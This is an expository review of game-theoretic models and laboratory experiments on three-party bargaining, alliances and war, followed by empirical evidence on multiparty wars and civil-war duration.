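Nakao (2020), in *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War*, starts from a model in which peace follows from geography. A central state has one dispute with a western neighbour and another with an eastern neighbour, and the two neighbours are too far apart to fight each other. If each prize is worth 1, every war is an even contest and fighting costs each side 0.1, then each neighbour expects 0.4 from war. The centre offers each of them 0.4, and both accept. The three states are not competing for a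 single prize, and neither neighbour gains from the other's war, so the model consists of two separate two-party bargains, each with its own bargaining range.

Peace can fail when the result on one front affects strength on the other. In one of Nakao's models, the centre does not know how costly war would be for the west, so it may offer too little. If that cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4 and the centre's own cost is 0.1, the centre's best offer leads to war 37.5 percent of the time. The east must then decide whether to attack at once or wait. Suppose its chance of winning is 0.5 if it attacks while the centre is fighting the west. If it waits, its chance falls to 0.2 if the centre wins that war and rises to 0.7 if the centre loses. When both results are equally likely, waiting gives the east an average chance of 0.45, so it attacks at once. Nakao compares this to Russia's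 challenge to Napoleon while France was fighting in Spain.

In the other model, the centre starts the western war by deliberately making an offer the west will refuse. A quick victory would free its army for the east. Suppose the centre has a 0.7 chance of winning quickly in the west and otherwise loses quickly. Its chance of winning in the east would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 after a victory or fall to 0.3 after a defeat. On average, that chance rises by 0.22 to 0.72, so fighting in the west is worthwhile if the two sides' costs there total less than 0.22 of the eastern prize. The west's costs count too because the centre makes the offers, and in a peaceful deal it could have kept everything both sides saved by not fighting. Nakao's example is Germany's plan to defeat France within six weeks in 1914, before Russia was ready.

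In this second model, the shift in strength is enough to cause the western war. Private information about the east's costs explains only why fighting may follow in the east too. The link between the fronts also gives the two neighbours a reason to fight at the same time, since they can achieve more together than separately.

| Model | Result | Assumption responsible | A change that can reverse the result |
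|---|---|---|---|
| Contest formula, d = 1 | always a stable division | odds match shares of strength | a bonus for allies |
| Contest formula, d = 2, three equal actors | empty core if war costs a pair less than 0.13 | a pair wins more often than its share of strength | a costlier war |
| Ray, divisible prize | no peaceful division among five equal groups | small groups try harder | destruction of more than a tenth of the prize |
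| Ray, public good | always a peaceful division | opponents share a good, and money can compensate | opponents with nothing in common |
| Gallop, policy | sometimes no peaceful policy | the winner decides for everyone, and states cannot pay one another | payments between states |
| Gallop, divisible good | always a peaceful division | fixed strengths, with odds in proportion | a bonus for allies |
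| Krainin | no war | full information and a single round of bargaining | private information or repeated bargaining |
| Nakao, basic model | no war | two separate prizes on unconnected fronts | a victory on one front that adds strength on the other |

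## Models in which allies cannot bind themselves

The core assumes that allies keep their bargains, but armed actors often have nobody to enforce those bargains. Once the third actor is gone, the stronger ally can turn on the weaker one, and a weak actor that expects this may refuse to join.

### Coalitions that survive their own victory

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model actors who cannot make binding promises to their allies. Each actor has a fixed strength. Any coalition with more than half of the total strength can remove everyone else, with certainty and without losses, and the survivors share the prize in proportion to their strength. But the survivors can then do the same to one another. A winning coalition is self-enforcing if no group within it would later remove the other members.

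Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 5, 4 and 3. In peace they get 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25 of the prize. Any two can defeat the third, so the core is empty. If B and C removed A and stayed allies, they would get 0.57 and 0.43. But B is stronger than C, so B would remove C next and take everything. C therefore turns B down, and both B and C turn A down for the same reason. No alliance forms, and all three survive with their original shares.

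For larger groups, the model works upwards from the smallest coalitions.

1. A single actor is self-enforcing, because it has no partner to fear.
2. For any larger group, list the smaller coalitions inside it that hold more than half of its strength. If one of these is self-enforcing, it will remove the other members, so the group is not self-enforcing. If none is, the group is self-enforcing.
3. Apply step 2 to every pair, then to every group of three, and so on up to the full set of actors.
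4. If the full set is self-enforcing, everyone survives. Otherwise the self-enforcing winning coalition with the least total strength takes over, because a smaller total gives each member a larger share.

*Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) gives an example with four actors, A, B, C and D, whose strengths are 20, 11, 7 and 3. A cannot defeat the other three, whose combined strength is 21. A also cannot find an ally, because once any one of the others is gone, A is stronger than the rest combined and can remove them too. B, C and D could defeat A by 21 to 20, but B would then have 11 against the combined 10 of C and D, and would remove them both. C and D therefore leave A alone, and all four survive.

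A small change reverses this. If B has 10 and C has 8, the total is the same, but B can no longer defeat C and D together. The three weaker actors are now in the same position as the actors with 5, 4 and 3, so they can trust one another enough to remove A. A loses everything, although its own strength has not changed, because B can no longer betray its partners.

Under the procedure, a group of nearly equal actors survives intact if it has three, seven or fifteen members. A group of four, five or six shrinks to a ruling group of three, because three of them can win together and no pair among those three is safe.

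Exact ties matter a great deal, however. With strengths of 4, 3 and 3, B and C can remove A and keep half the prize each, because neither can then remove the other. If B were stronger than C by any amount, C would refuse and the peace would hold. A real ally would hardly treat an equal partner and a slightly stronger one so differently. The model produces this difference because it assumes that the slightest advantage guarantees victory.

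### When the outcome of a fight is uncertain

Polborn and Polborn replace certain victory with the contest formula from the previous models, in which the exponent d measures how decisive strength is. They had in mind power struggles such as those after Lenin's death. As before, two actors can agree to attack the third, but one actor can also attack another on its own. The third can then join either side or stay out. Losers are eliminated permanently, fighting destroys nothing, and nobody can buy off an attacker.

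When d is above 1, the stronger of two survivors always wants to fight, because its chance of winning is greater than its share in peace. Every war therefore ends with a single winner, and an actor considering an alliance has to multiply the chance that the alliance wins by the chance that the actor then defeats its partner.

If three actors are equally strong and d = 2, any two beat the third four times in five, and each then has an even chance against the other. An ally can expect 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the prize, compared with a third in peace, so each joins even though it knows its partner will turn on it. An even chance of the whole prize is worth as much on average as a guaranteed half, so deterring a pair of equal actors takes the same war cost as when allies keep their word.

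Any two of the three will therefore agree to attack the third when all three are close enough in strength. As the gap between two partners widens, the weaker one's chance of winning the final fight falls, and it falls faster when d is higher. The table shows what the weaker partner can expect when A, B and C have strengths of 5, 4 and 3. In the columns for allies who keep their bargain, the winners share the prize in proportion to strength.

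| Alliance | Weaker partner's share in peace | d = 2, allies keep their bargain | d = 2, allies fight each other | d = 5, allies keep their bargain | d = 5, allies fight each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C against A | C: 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| A and C against B | C: 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| A and B against C | B: 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

If allies were sure to keep their bargains, every pair would want to attack. Without that assurance, C rejects both possible partners. At d = 2, B still accepts A's offer, because together they have a 90 percent chance of beating C, and B then has a 39 percent chance of beating A. When d exceeds about 2.8, B also refuses, so no pair can agree to attack.

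Peace still fails at d = 5, because B can start a war alone. C would prefer peace, which is worth 0.25 to it, but peace is no longer possible once B has attacked A. If C stays out, it will probably have to face A, and its chance of winning the prize is 0.10. If it joins B, its chance is 0.16. C therefore joins, and B's expected share rises from 0.33 to 0.68. Polborn and Polborn prove that B can force C to join in this way whenever the three differ in strength, no one is as strong as the other two together, and d is high enough.

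Even when strength is almost fully decisive, C still does better by joining B. At d = 20, C's chance is about 3 in 1,000 if it joins and less than 1 in 10,000 if it stays out. The peace in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model depends on C being able to refuse, and C loses that option once another actor has started a war.

In this model, bystanders never join the stronger side, and very weak actors always stay out. A bystander that joined the stronger side would risk defeat in the first fight and, if it won, would face the stronger actor in the second. A bystander that stays out avoids the first risk and may face the weaker actor instead.

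### The narrow conditions for peace

A three-way peace lasts in this model only if several conditions hold together. The exponent d must be above 1, because below that the weakest actor does better by attacking both of the others than by accepting its share. With strengths of 5, 4 and 3 and d = 0.5, for instance, C would win a three-way fight 29 percent of the time. Also, no actor can have more than half of the total strength. At d = 2, an actor with 60 percent of the strength beats the other two together 69 percent of the time, so it has no reason to settle for 60 percent of the prize.

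For peace, the strengths must also differ enough to discourage pacts without making a lone attack profitable for anyone. Polborn and Polborn find peace mainly where the two weaker actors together are barely stronger than the strongest. When d is only a little above 1, the two weaker actors must be nearly equal. At d = 3, they must be clearly unequal, and above a d of about 20, practically no distribution is peaceful. No distribution that is peaceful at d = 1.2 is also peaceful at d = 3.

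Strengths of 0.49 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.24 for C meet the conditions at d = 1.2. C would get 0.238 from an alliance with B, compared with the 0.24 it has. B would get 0.263 from an alliance with A, compared with the 0.27 it has. A would get 0.471 by attacking B and C one at a time while the other stayed out, compared with the 0.49 it has. All three therefore prefer peace, but C by only 0.002 of the prize.

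The peaceful area may be even smaller than Polborn and Polborn's figures show. Polborn and Polborn treat strengths of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for A, B and C as peaceful at d = 2.2, and they report that the strongest actor attacks alone only when d is between about 1.2 and 2. But by the payoffs in their model, A gains from attacking B. C has a 2.3 percent chance of winning the prize if it helps B and a 3.5 percent chance if it stays out, so it stays out. A then has a 60 percent chance of beating both B and C, which is better than its half share in peace.

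Polborn and Polborn's test compares each option with a lasting peace. They prove that no fixed order of moves would make more distributions peaceful, as long as every actor gets at least one chance to start a war, but they don't claim the same for changes to the fighting itself. They assume that victors come out of a battle as strong as they went in, although casualties could weaken them and captured resources could strengthen them. Weakness after a fight can favour peace, as in a "truel", a duel among three people who take turns to shoot, where a good shot may hold fire because killing one opponent leaves the shooter exposed to the other.

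### Ceding resources to survive

The threat of betrayal can also save an actor in the middle of a war. *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (Wagner 1986) models states that fight over the resources that give them their strength. A state with more than half of the total can defeat all the others. Attackers absorb a victim's resources gradually, and states can redirect their forces during the war.

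Suppose that A, B and C have 5, 4 and 3 units, and that A and B attack C. C can send all its forces against B and leave A unopposed. A then absorbs C's resources, but if it gets more than 6 units, half of the total, it can defeat B as well. B has to change sides to stop this, and C survives with whatever it has left. The amount C keeps depends on how fast A takes resources and how quickly B can redirect its forces. Wagner argues more generally that states dividing up a victim cannot stop their allies from taking advantage, and that this helps to preserve the victim's independence. Wagner suggests the conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany as a possible example.

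Robert Powell and Emerson Niou each pointed out to Wagner that C could do better by giving up resources before the attack. Niou and Peter Ordeshook developed the idea in their own 1986 theory of the balance of power. C gives one unit to A, leaving A with 6, B with 4 and C with 2. B and C now have 6 between them, which is not enough to defeat A. Both also have reason to resist any further gain by A, since even a small one would give it more than half. If B attacked C, A could intervene, gain more than half and take everything. C gives the unit to A instead of B because A needs only one unit to reach half, whereas B needs two.

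Wagner accepted this result only for cases where C can complete the transfer before B can respond. If B has time to make a counter-offer, B and C both do better by uniting against A when A tries to exploit C's weakness. C survives either way, but A may not reach half.

In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) derived a balance of power from a game in which no outside authority enforces agreements. They found conditions under which every state keeps its sovereignty, but compared their model to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. According to Polborn and Polborn, stability in that model requires one state to control exactly half the resources. The balance in Jordan's "wealth is power" pillage game is similar.

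A weak state may owe its survival to a balance of power and still lose much of its share of the prize. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989) define system stability as the condition that no state faces a loss of sovereignty. Resource stability is more demanding, because it requires that the distribution of wealth and power change only when some economies do better than others. The move from 5, 4 and 3 to 6, 4 and 2 is consistent with system stability, since all three states survive. But the starting distribution was not resource-stable, since C had to give up a third of its resources.

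Uneven growth can upset even the new distribution. If A's economy grows by 10 percent while the others do not grow, A has 6.6 units out of 12.6, which is more than half, and B and C can no longer stop it. They would have to act before the growth took place. Ordeshook and colleagues include uneven growth and preventive war in their theory for this reason, along with geography and the costs of war.

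The balance also depends on C's willingness to help B. Under Polborn and Polborn's rules with d = 2, if A, B and C have strengths of 6, 4 and 2 and A attacks B, C has a 10 percent chance of ending up with the prize if it helps B and a 13 percent chance if it doesn't. C therefore stays out, and A has a 62 percent chance of beating B and then C. A division that gives the strongest state half of all resources is stable only if the weaker states are sure to unite when it attacks.

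### Strength that changes over time

A state that expects to become weaker has another reason to fight. *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman 2016) models any number of fully informed countries whose strength changes randomly over time, depending partly on how much each consumes. If the countries care enough about the future, war is inevitable and soon spreads to the others. War never occurs in Krainin's earlier one-round model, so the difference comes from the changes over time.

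An example with two states shows how patience can make peace harder to keep. A and B share a prize worth 1 a year. A has a 70 percent chance of winning a war this year, but expects to be no stronger than B from next year. A would lose the equivalent of two years' prize by fighting, and the winner would keep the whole prize permanently. B can offer A everything this year, but cannot bind itself to give A more than half in later years.

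If A values each year's prize at 80 percent of the previous year's, permanent control is worth 5. War is then worth 0.7 × 5 − 2 = 1.5 to A and the best peace is worth 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so A accepts the offer. If the figure is 95 percent, permanent control is worth 20, war is worth 12 and the best peace is worth 10.5, so A fights. A suffers the losses from war only once, but the gains from winning recur every year, and a patient state gives those later gains more weight.

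Krainin and Wiseman find that when countries have limited patience, peace is easier to sustain if military strength is equal or if something preserves the existing inequalities. The first finding seems to contradict Polborn and Polborn, for whom near-equality is dangerous, and Wagner, whose more stable distributions are unequal. The models cover different incentives to fight. Equality makes an ally less frightening, which helps two actors combine against a third, but it also means that no state has a temporary lead to exploit before it disappears. Which effect is stronger in a given conflict depends on whether the main danger comes from new alliances or from shifts in strength.

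Krainin and Wiseman also find that the number of countries has no consistent effect on peace. Wagner showed that systems of two to five actors can be stable and that, in one precise sense, three is the most stable number. Neither result supports a rule that each additional armed actor makes war more likely.

### How far distrust protects the third actor

William Riker argued in 1962 that international systems are unstable. Wagner traced the flaw in this argument to cooperative game theory's assumption that coalitions can enforce their agreements. He concluded that the international system may become less stable as states get better at making binding agreements. Three changes to the example with strengths of 5, 4 and 3 show how greater trust between two allies can harm the third actor.

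Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin allow the threshold for victory to be higher than one half, which makes defence easier. Suppose that a coalition needs more than 60 percent of the strength. A and B together hold 75 percent, so they can still remove C. But A has only 56 percent of the pair's strength, so it cannot remove B afterwards. B therefore has nothing to fear from A, and they remove C. With a threshold of one half, A could have removed B next, and that danger kept B from joining an attack on C. All three are safe again only if the threshold is 75 percent or more, because then no pair can win.

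Partial disarmament can have the same effect. In a 2019 extension of the model that Polborn and Polborn cite, Xinyu Fan lets actors destroy some of their own strength to become credible allies. If B gives up one of its four units, B and C have three each. Together they can still defeat A, and neither can then defeat the other, so each expects half the prize. A can make a similar offer by cutting its own strength to match B's or C's, which brings back the competition for partners found in the majority game.

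The prospect of a destructive war between former allies also works as a guarantee that they will keep the peace. If removing A would destroy a tenth of the prize, and a later war between B and C would destroy half of what remained, B would rather keep 57 percent of the remainder in peace than fight for 50 percent. C can rely on this, so after removing A, B can expect 0.51 of the original prize and C 0.39, much more than they have now. Polborn and Polborn describe a similar case in which A, B and C have strengths of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A attacks C, B stays out, and A and B then keep the peace because a war between such close rivals would be too destructive. They present this as a case in which the destructiveness of war upsets a peace. However, A would have attacked B if war destroyed nothing, so the destructiveness mainly changes who the victim is.

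In several of the models, reliable alliances between two actors can endanger a third. The models give less support to the idea that distrust between allies is enough to keep the peace. Distrust offers no protection when the allies are equally strong and fighting destroys nothing, and in the table A and B still attack C at d = 2. At d = 5 distrust prevents every agreed attack, but B still starts a war alone. Distrust works best where nobody can start a war alone and the weaker partner is almost certain to lose the final fight.

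Scholars of authoritarian rule disagree about how common stable power-sharing is. Polborn and Polborn cite Gordon Tullock's observation that stable power-sharing among equals is very rare. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin 2026), a survey of research on authoritarian rule, cites Newson and Trebbi (2018), who consider the image of a winner-take-all struggle misleading because many authoritarian regimes are balances among factions that cannot defeat one another. These balances are weak evidence that distrust is protective, since the factions may keep the peace simply because fighting would do them too much harm.

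A binding agreement can also protect all three actors, as Coase's penalties would, if all three sign it before any two sign one of their own. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin exclude such an agreement by assumption, as do Polborn and Polborn. Better means of commitment, including any that AI systems might use with one another, are therefore dangerous mainly when two actors can bind themselves sooner or more firmly than all three can.

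## Laboratory experiments with people

Experimenters decide who can make offers and whether deals are binding, and they pay participants according to the deals they reach. They can also change how much a pair can secure by itself, so that the same participants bargain sometimes with a core and sometimes without one.

### Bargaining with and without a core

Shinoda and Funaki (2025), in *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining*, made this comparison with 360 students in Tokyo. In each round, three players called A, B and C had five minutes to agree on a division of up to 120 points. Any two could instead leave out the third and share what that pair was worth. A player left alone got nothing. Anyone could make an offer at any time, and the whole group saw it. Players had to wait 15 seconds before accepting an offer, which gave an excluded player time to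 make a better one. Once everyone included in an offer had accepted it, the deal was final.

The students played ten games that differed only in what the pairs were worth. In one, A and B could secure 100 points, A and C 90, and B and C 70. Satisfying every pair would take half the sum of these amounts, or 130 points, so the core was empty. In another, the pairs were worth 90, 70 and 50, and satisfying them all would take only 105 points, so a stable division existed. The core was empty in five of the ten games.

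Groups bargained 1,200 times and reached a three-way agreement 367 times, or 31 percent. In most of the other cases, A made a deal with B or C. Few groups ran out of time, and B and C rarely formed a pair. The table shows the chances of a three-way agreement that Shinoda and Funaki's regression implies for groups that played the ten games in the standard order.

| Conditions | Core empty | Core not empty |
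|---|---|---|
| New partners each round, no chat | 7% | 35% |
| Same partners throughout, no chat | 9% | 40% |
| New partners each round, chat | 15% | 52% |
| Same partners throughout, chat | 32% | 74% |

A stable division (a nonempty core) makes agreement among all three much more likely, but even when one existed, strangers who could not chat left someone out about two times in three. Three-way agreements became more common as the core grew, and almost every group reached one in the game where the pairs were worth only 70, 50 and 30.

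In four of the games without a core, A and B could secure all 120 points alone, so excluding C wasted no points. A deal between A and C always wasted at least 20 points, yet 265 groups made one. In 242 of these, A got more than half of what A and B could have shared. C had to offer A better terms than an equal split with B, and the competition between B and C made the divisions more unequal as the sessions went on.

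Even the three-way agreements were often open to challenge. The most common, accounting for 148 of the 367, was an equal division, which was in the core in only one of the ten games. Shinoda and Funaki found that when a group accepted a division that some coalition could have overturned with a simple equal split, the usual reason was that B and C, the weakest pair, had ignored what they could get together. For example, if the pairs are worth 120, 100 and 90, and the players settle on 60 for A, 40 for B and 20 for C, then B and C could leave with their 90 and take 45 each. The core is defined on the assumption that every coalition able to gain will act. A division can therefore survive even when the core is empty, because nobody tries the coalition that would upset it.

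Equal players left someone out even more often. In *Equal division among the few* (Funaki, Sol and Willinger, 2021), any pair could share 260 points and all three players could share 300. A randomly chosen player proposed a deal, and if anyone included in it refused, one of the other players made the next proposal. The core is empty because any pair can secure 87 percent of the prize. Only one of 720 rounds ended without agreement, but more than 86 percent ended with a deal between two players, who gave up 40 points by excluding the third. All three would have gained if two players who took 130 each had instead taken 135 each and given the third 30.

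In half of the sessions, everyone received an extra 100 points whatever happened. The extra points do not change the bargaining problem, but pairs formed in 95 percent of rounds, compared with 78 percent in the other sessions. Funaki and colleagues suggest that people felt less guilty about excluding someone who would still get something. Without the extra points, three-way deals were more common than pairs in the first round, but pairs were more common by the second.

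Pairs usually split the prize equally, and more so with practice. Among the theories that allow waste, Moldovanu's comes closest to this result. Szopa's experiment showed, however, that an empty core does not always lead to exclusion.

### Free conversation and clear rights

Lu and Stancsics (2024) report in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining* that few of Shinoda and Funaki's players used the chat much. Lu and Stancsics therefore built their own experiment around conversation. Three players had five minutes to negotiate by chat and could write anything they liked. One player was indispensable, since no coalition could produce anything without that player. The other two were interchangeable, but the group produced more with both of them than with one.

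The indispensable player's share rose as a deal with a single partner became more valuable, but that player got a very large share only by leaving out one of the other two. Many groups divided everything equally, even though players who did better in an earlier task were more likely to get the strong position. In one version, a player who added nothing to any coalition still received a fifth of the total on average. In theory, a veto player in a win-or-lose game can keep the whole prize, but people who have to talk to the other players seldom demand that much.

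Clear rights may also help people settle. In *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem*, Aivazian, Callen and McCracken (2009) varied whether a core existed and who held which rights at the start. When the core was empty, groups reached more inefficient agreements and went through more rounds of cycling, especially if their rights were ill defined. These results only partly support Aivazian and Callen's side of the dispute with Coase, because suitable rights reduced the problem.

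By contrast, *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016) found that property rights had only a limited effect on efficiency. The two results are compatible if unclear rights reduce efficiency mainly when a coalition can exploit them at a third party's expense. The experimenter enforced the rights in these experiments, whereas armed actors may have to defend their own.

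### Committees that choose a policy

The best-known evidence that an empty core does little harm comes from experiments with committees. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, Fiorina and Plott (1978) had groups of five choose a point on a plane by majority vote. Each member earned more the closer the group's choice was to their own favourite point. Members could propose changes until a majority voted to stop.

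When there was a core, it predicted the decisions better than any other theory Fiorina and Plott compared. A small shift in one member's favourite point removed the core, but decisions still clustered in the middle of the plane. The results depended on when voting stopped, however. If the rules had ended the meeting as soon as one proposal had beaten five others, 17 of the 40 decisions in the main series would have been different.

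A committee that makes one decision has little opportunity to cycle, so *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) studied groups with the same preferences that decided repeatedly. It reports that when a core existed, the groups' choices moved away from it over time, and that the absence of a core had no noticeable effect. *Experiments on the Core* (1981) had already concluded that the existence of a core does not by itself determine what committees choose.

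How far the members' interests diverge seems to matter more than whether a core exists. In committees of five that made 20 decisions in a row, when the members' favourite points were close together, the average change from one decision to the next was 6 units on the plane with a core and 9 without. When the points were far apart, the average change was 25 units with a core and 28 without. A contest over a single prize is an extreme case of opposed interests, because even a roughly equal division leaves each rival wanting more, whereas a central policy can suit several people fairly well. The stability of these committees is therefore weak evidence that three rivals would settle.

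### Dividing a fixed sum by majority vote

Baron and Ferejohn's bargaining game comes closer to a contest over one prize. In theory, when three patient players play it, the proposer should keep about two thirds of the money and give one partner the rest. *The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2025) pooled the data from every experiment on the majority version of this game up to 2018. The experiments differed in group size, voting weights, the cost of delay and whether players could communicate. The pooled data gave little support for the predicted size of the proposer's share.

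Tremewan and Vanberg (2015), in *The dynamics of coalition formation*, let players abandon an agreement at any moment. Seventy-two people played 20 games each, in groups of three. Their screens showed a triangle of circles, each standing for a division of 12 points. At the end of each second, the computer paid out a division if at least two players had selected its circle. Each game ended after 30 seconds of payments. Seconds without agreement paid nothing and did not count toward the 30, so bargaining cost players no money.

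This is the majority game from the first section, played repeatedly at high speed. The table shows the share of paid time that groups spent in each kind of division and how long agreements lasted on average.

| Division | Share of time, games 1–10 | Share of time, games 11–20 | Average length, games 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal among all three (4, 4, 4) | 21% | 20% | 6.3 seconds |
| Equal between two (6, 6, 0) | 21% | 31% | 2.0 seconds |
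| Unequal between two | 25% | 35% | 1.6 seconds |
| Unequal among all three | 33% | 14% | 1.4 seconds |

In the later games, players spent two thirds of the time in agreements that left somebody with nothing, up from less than half in the earlier games. Most of these agreements broke down almost immediately. Judging from the figures, a typical group went through about 15 agreements in 30 seconds of payments.

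Pairs broke down much as they do in the theory's cycle of offers. After an equal split between two players, one of them most often formed a new pair with the excluded player, often for a larger share. After an unequal split, the excluded player most often joined the partner with the smaller share, who could be won over with a smaller offer. In the last ten games, 87 percent of offers and 78 percent of acceptances gave the player who made them at least as much as before.

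Constant switching of partners also made earnings more equal. If one pair had held together for a whole game, its members would have earned 18 euros each and the third player nothing, a standard deviation of about 8.5 euros. The actual standard deviation was 4 euros. Players lost nothing by the act of switching, whereas armed actors might lose lives and territory each time they change partners in a war.

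The equal three-way division lasted three times as long as an equal split between two players, although any pair could gain by leaving it. People who scored high on agreeableness in a personality test chose it more often, as would be expected if they cared about fairness. So did people who described themselves as unwilling to take risks, perhaps because they saw that it was the safest agreement available. A player who gives up 4 points a second for 6 may soon have none, and Rubinstein assumed in his theory that players are cautious about this risk. But many players were not so cautious, since groups spent only a fifth of their time in the equal division.

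Tremewan and Vanberg also looked for loyalty between partners. At first, players were less likely to accept a better offer if their current partner had already turned down better offers. This effect disappeared in the later games once they accounted for individual differences. In the 2016 version of the study, they report that players more often gave up a short-term gain to stay in a coalition that had proved stable. An alliance may therefore become somewhat firmer after it has held together for a while, even without a binding contract.

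Two partners usually split equally in Funaki and colleagues' experiment but more often split unequally in Tremewan and Vanberg's. The right to make a counter-offer helps to explain the difference. In Funaki and colleagues' experiment, the excluded player could act only if somebody refused the deal, and an accepted deal ended the round. In Tremewan and Vanberg's, the excluded player could start bidding for a new partner immediately.

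### Alliances in contests

In all these experiments, a pair could take its payoff for certain. In a contest, players pay for effort that improves their chances of winning, but an ally may leave most of the effort to its partner. *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2013) reports on contests among three players, some of whom could choose whether to ally. Players who had chosen their alliance free-rode less than players whom the experimenters had forced into one. Players willing to put in more effort than average preferred to fight alone.

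The players who would have made the strongest allies were often the least willing to join an alliance. In the 2015 version, Herbst and colleagues explain that weakly motivated players gain most from an alliance because they can rely on a partner's effort, which gives a strongly motivated player a reason to stay out. They also found some evidence that allies try harder when they have formed the alliance voluntarily. Models that add allies' strengths together leave out both effects. Players who faced a two-person alliance alone put in much less effort than players in a contest among three individuals, so a pair may win partly because being outnumbered discourages its opponent.

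After winning, allies may have to decide who gets the prize. In experiments where two allies could fight each other after beating an outsider, letting them make non-binding declarations of peaceful intentions did not make a peaceful division more likely. Allies also fought each other more often and more fiercely when one had contributed much more than the other to their joint effort. These findings fit the weak ally's suspicion of its partner in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model.

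People do not always act on that suspicion. Experimenters have tested a version of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's game with players of strength 20, 35 and 45. As in the earlier example with strengths of 5, 4 and 3, players who look ahead should refuse a pact with someone stronger, and all three should survive.

All three players almost never survived in more than half of the groups. The players with strengths of 35 and 45 tended to propose a pact with the weakest player, who accepted about half of these offers. Distrust protects the third player only if the weaker ally sees the danger in the pact, and many did not. All three survived more often with practice.

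Experience had opposite effects under different rules. Players learned to leave somebody out when partners could count on a payoff, even for a few seconds, but more of them learned to keep all three in when a partner could eliminate them. A taste for fairness cannot explain both trends, since it would favour three-way agreements under both sets of rules. Players seem to have learned what each set of rules rewarded, which gives some reason to take the theory seriously for experienced, calculating actors.

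### Small stakes and enforced rules

Fairness held some blockable divisions together, but it also helped pairs form, because two people can agree on an equal split as easily as three. Its effect on the excluded player varied. Chat in Shinoda and Funaki's experiment moved about four points from A to the other two players, while the guaranteed payment in Funaki and colleagues' experiment made exclusion more common. Armed actors who regard one another as enemies may have fewer scruples than students.

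The sums at stake were also small. Shinoda and Funaki's students earned about 13 dollars in 90 minutes, and each of Tremewan and Vanberg's groups shared 36 euros. Fiorina and Plott found that committees behaved very differently when the stakes were high, and they doubted that people could learn much about politics from experiments with little or no money. In the game with strengths of 20, 35 and 45, however, raising the pot from 5 dollars to as much as 50 only slightly increased the number of three-way agreements. Bargaining experiments in poorer countries have offered sums worth more than a week's work, and in one case three months' spending, with mixed results on whether such stakes change behaviour.

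Money, even a large sum, is a poor substitute for survival as the stake in an experiment. A student who loses everything in one round starts the next with the same rights as before, while a defeated state may not get another round. Fear of elimination might make a weak actor more careful about joining an alliance, or more desperate to join one before its rivals do.

Bargaining in the laboratory probably looks more peaceful than an armed conflict would be because the computer enforces agreements. In most of the bargaining experiments, it ended the round as soon as a deal was complete, so the excluded player could not come back with a better offer. When Tremewan and Vanberg removed this rule, most agreements lasted only a second or two. Even then, players could not seize points that others had already earned or take away a rival's vote.

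No experiment seems to have tested a pillage game. Kerber and colleagues allowed for unequal strengths partly to make such tests possible. They suggest that experimenters try formulas in which strength does not rise linearly with wealth, because the simple linear formula seldom gives a stable set in which all three actors hold something.

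## Evidence from wars and power struggles

An experimenter can set how much of the prize each pair of players can secure, but in a war nobody observes those amounts. Most possible coalitions never fight, so there is no record of how well they would have done, and a coalition that does fight shows only one of the results it could have had. Researchers have to estimate strength from troop numbers or territory, which is usually too rough for the balanced-weights test. Three equal actors have a stable division if each pair can secure at most two thirds of the prize, so an estimate of 0.7 that may be off by 0.1 either way doesn't show whether the core is empty. Peace doesn't show this either, because two actors may have excluded the third by threat. Researchers can count wars and changes of alliance and measure how long wars last, but each of these has several possible causes.

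### Wars with more parties

Gallop's figures for militarised disputes come from a dataset that Ghosn, Palmer and Bremer published in 2004. The chance of war is 2 percent with two states and 15 percent with more than two. With exactly three, it is about 10 percent.

Disputes that are already dangerous attract more participants, and this alone could produce the gap. Suppose that 1,000 disputes all begin with two states, and that 100 are grave, with a 25 percent chance of war, while 900 are minor, with a 1 percent chance. A third state joins 60 of the grave disputes and 45 of the minor ones, without affecting the chance of war. About 15 percent of the larger disputes then become wars, against 2 percent of those that stay between two states, the same percentages as in the real data. Some states also join after the fighting has begun. A fair comparison would count the parties at the start of each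 dispute and compare disputes that were equally serious.

Civil wars provide better evidence on how long fighting lasts. In *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, David Cunningham (2006) used monthly data on the parties to every civil war begun since the Second World War and found that wars with more "veto players" lasted much longer. Cunningham uses the term for parties that can each keep a war going alone, whereas in game theory a veto player is one that every winning coalition needs. In *Testing the effect of veto players on duration*, a chapter of his later book, Cunningham requires a veto player to have separate aims, a cohesive organisation and the military capacity to continue without help.

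David Cunningham's *Barriers to Peace in Civil War* (2011) covers more than 200 wars and counts the parties in each that could keep the war going alone. A war with four such parties was nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two. Wars with more of these parties also caused more casualties, were more likely to involve genocide and were followed by shorter periods of peace. Cunningham contrasts Rwanda, where the two combatants negotiated early and signed an agreement that could have ended the conflict, with Burundi, where talks began only after years of fighting and then took a decade to bring in every significant rebel group. A deal between two parties may be easier to reach, but it may not be any safer, since Rwanda's agreement did not prevent the genocide of 1994.

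Cunningham argues that extra parties prolong a war because fewer agreements are acceptable to everyone, the parties know less about one another, alliances shift, and each party is tempted to hold out for better terms. The lack of acceptable agreements and the shifting alliances could reflect an empty core, but the parties' limited knowledge of one another is the ordinary problem of private information. A correlation between the number of parties and the length of a war doesn't show which of these explains it. State weakness may also cause both, since a weak state allows many armed groups to form and can't defeat any of them.

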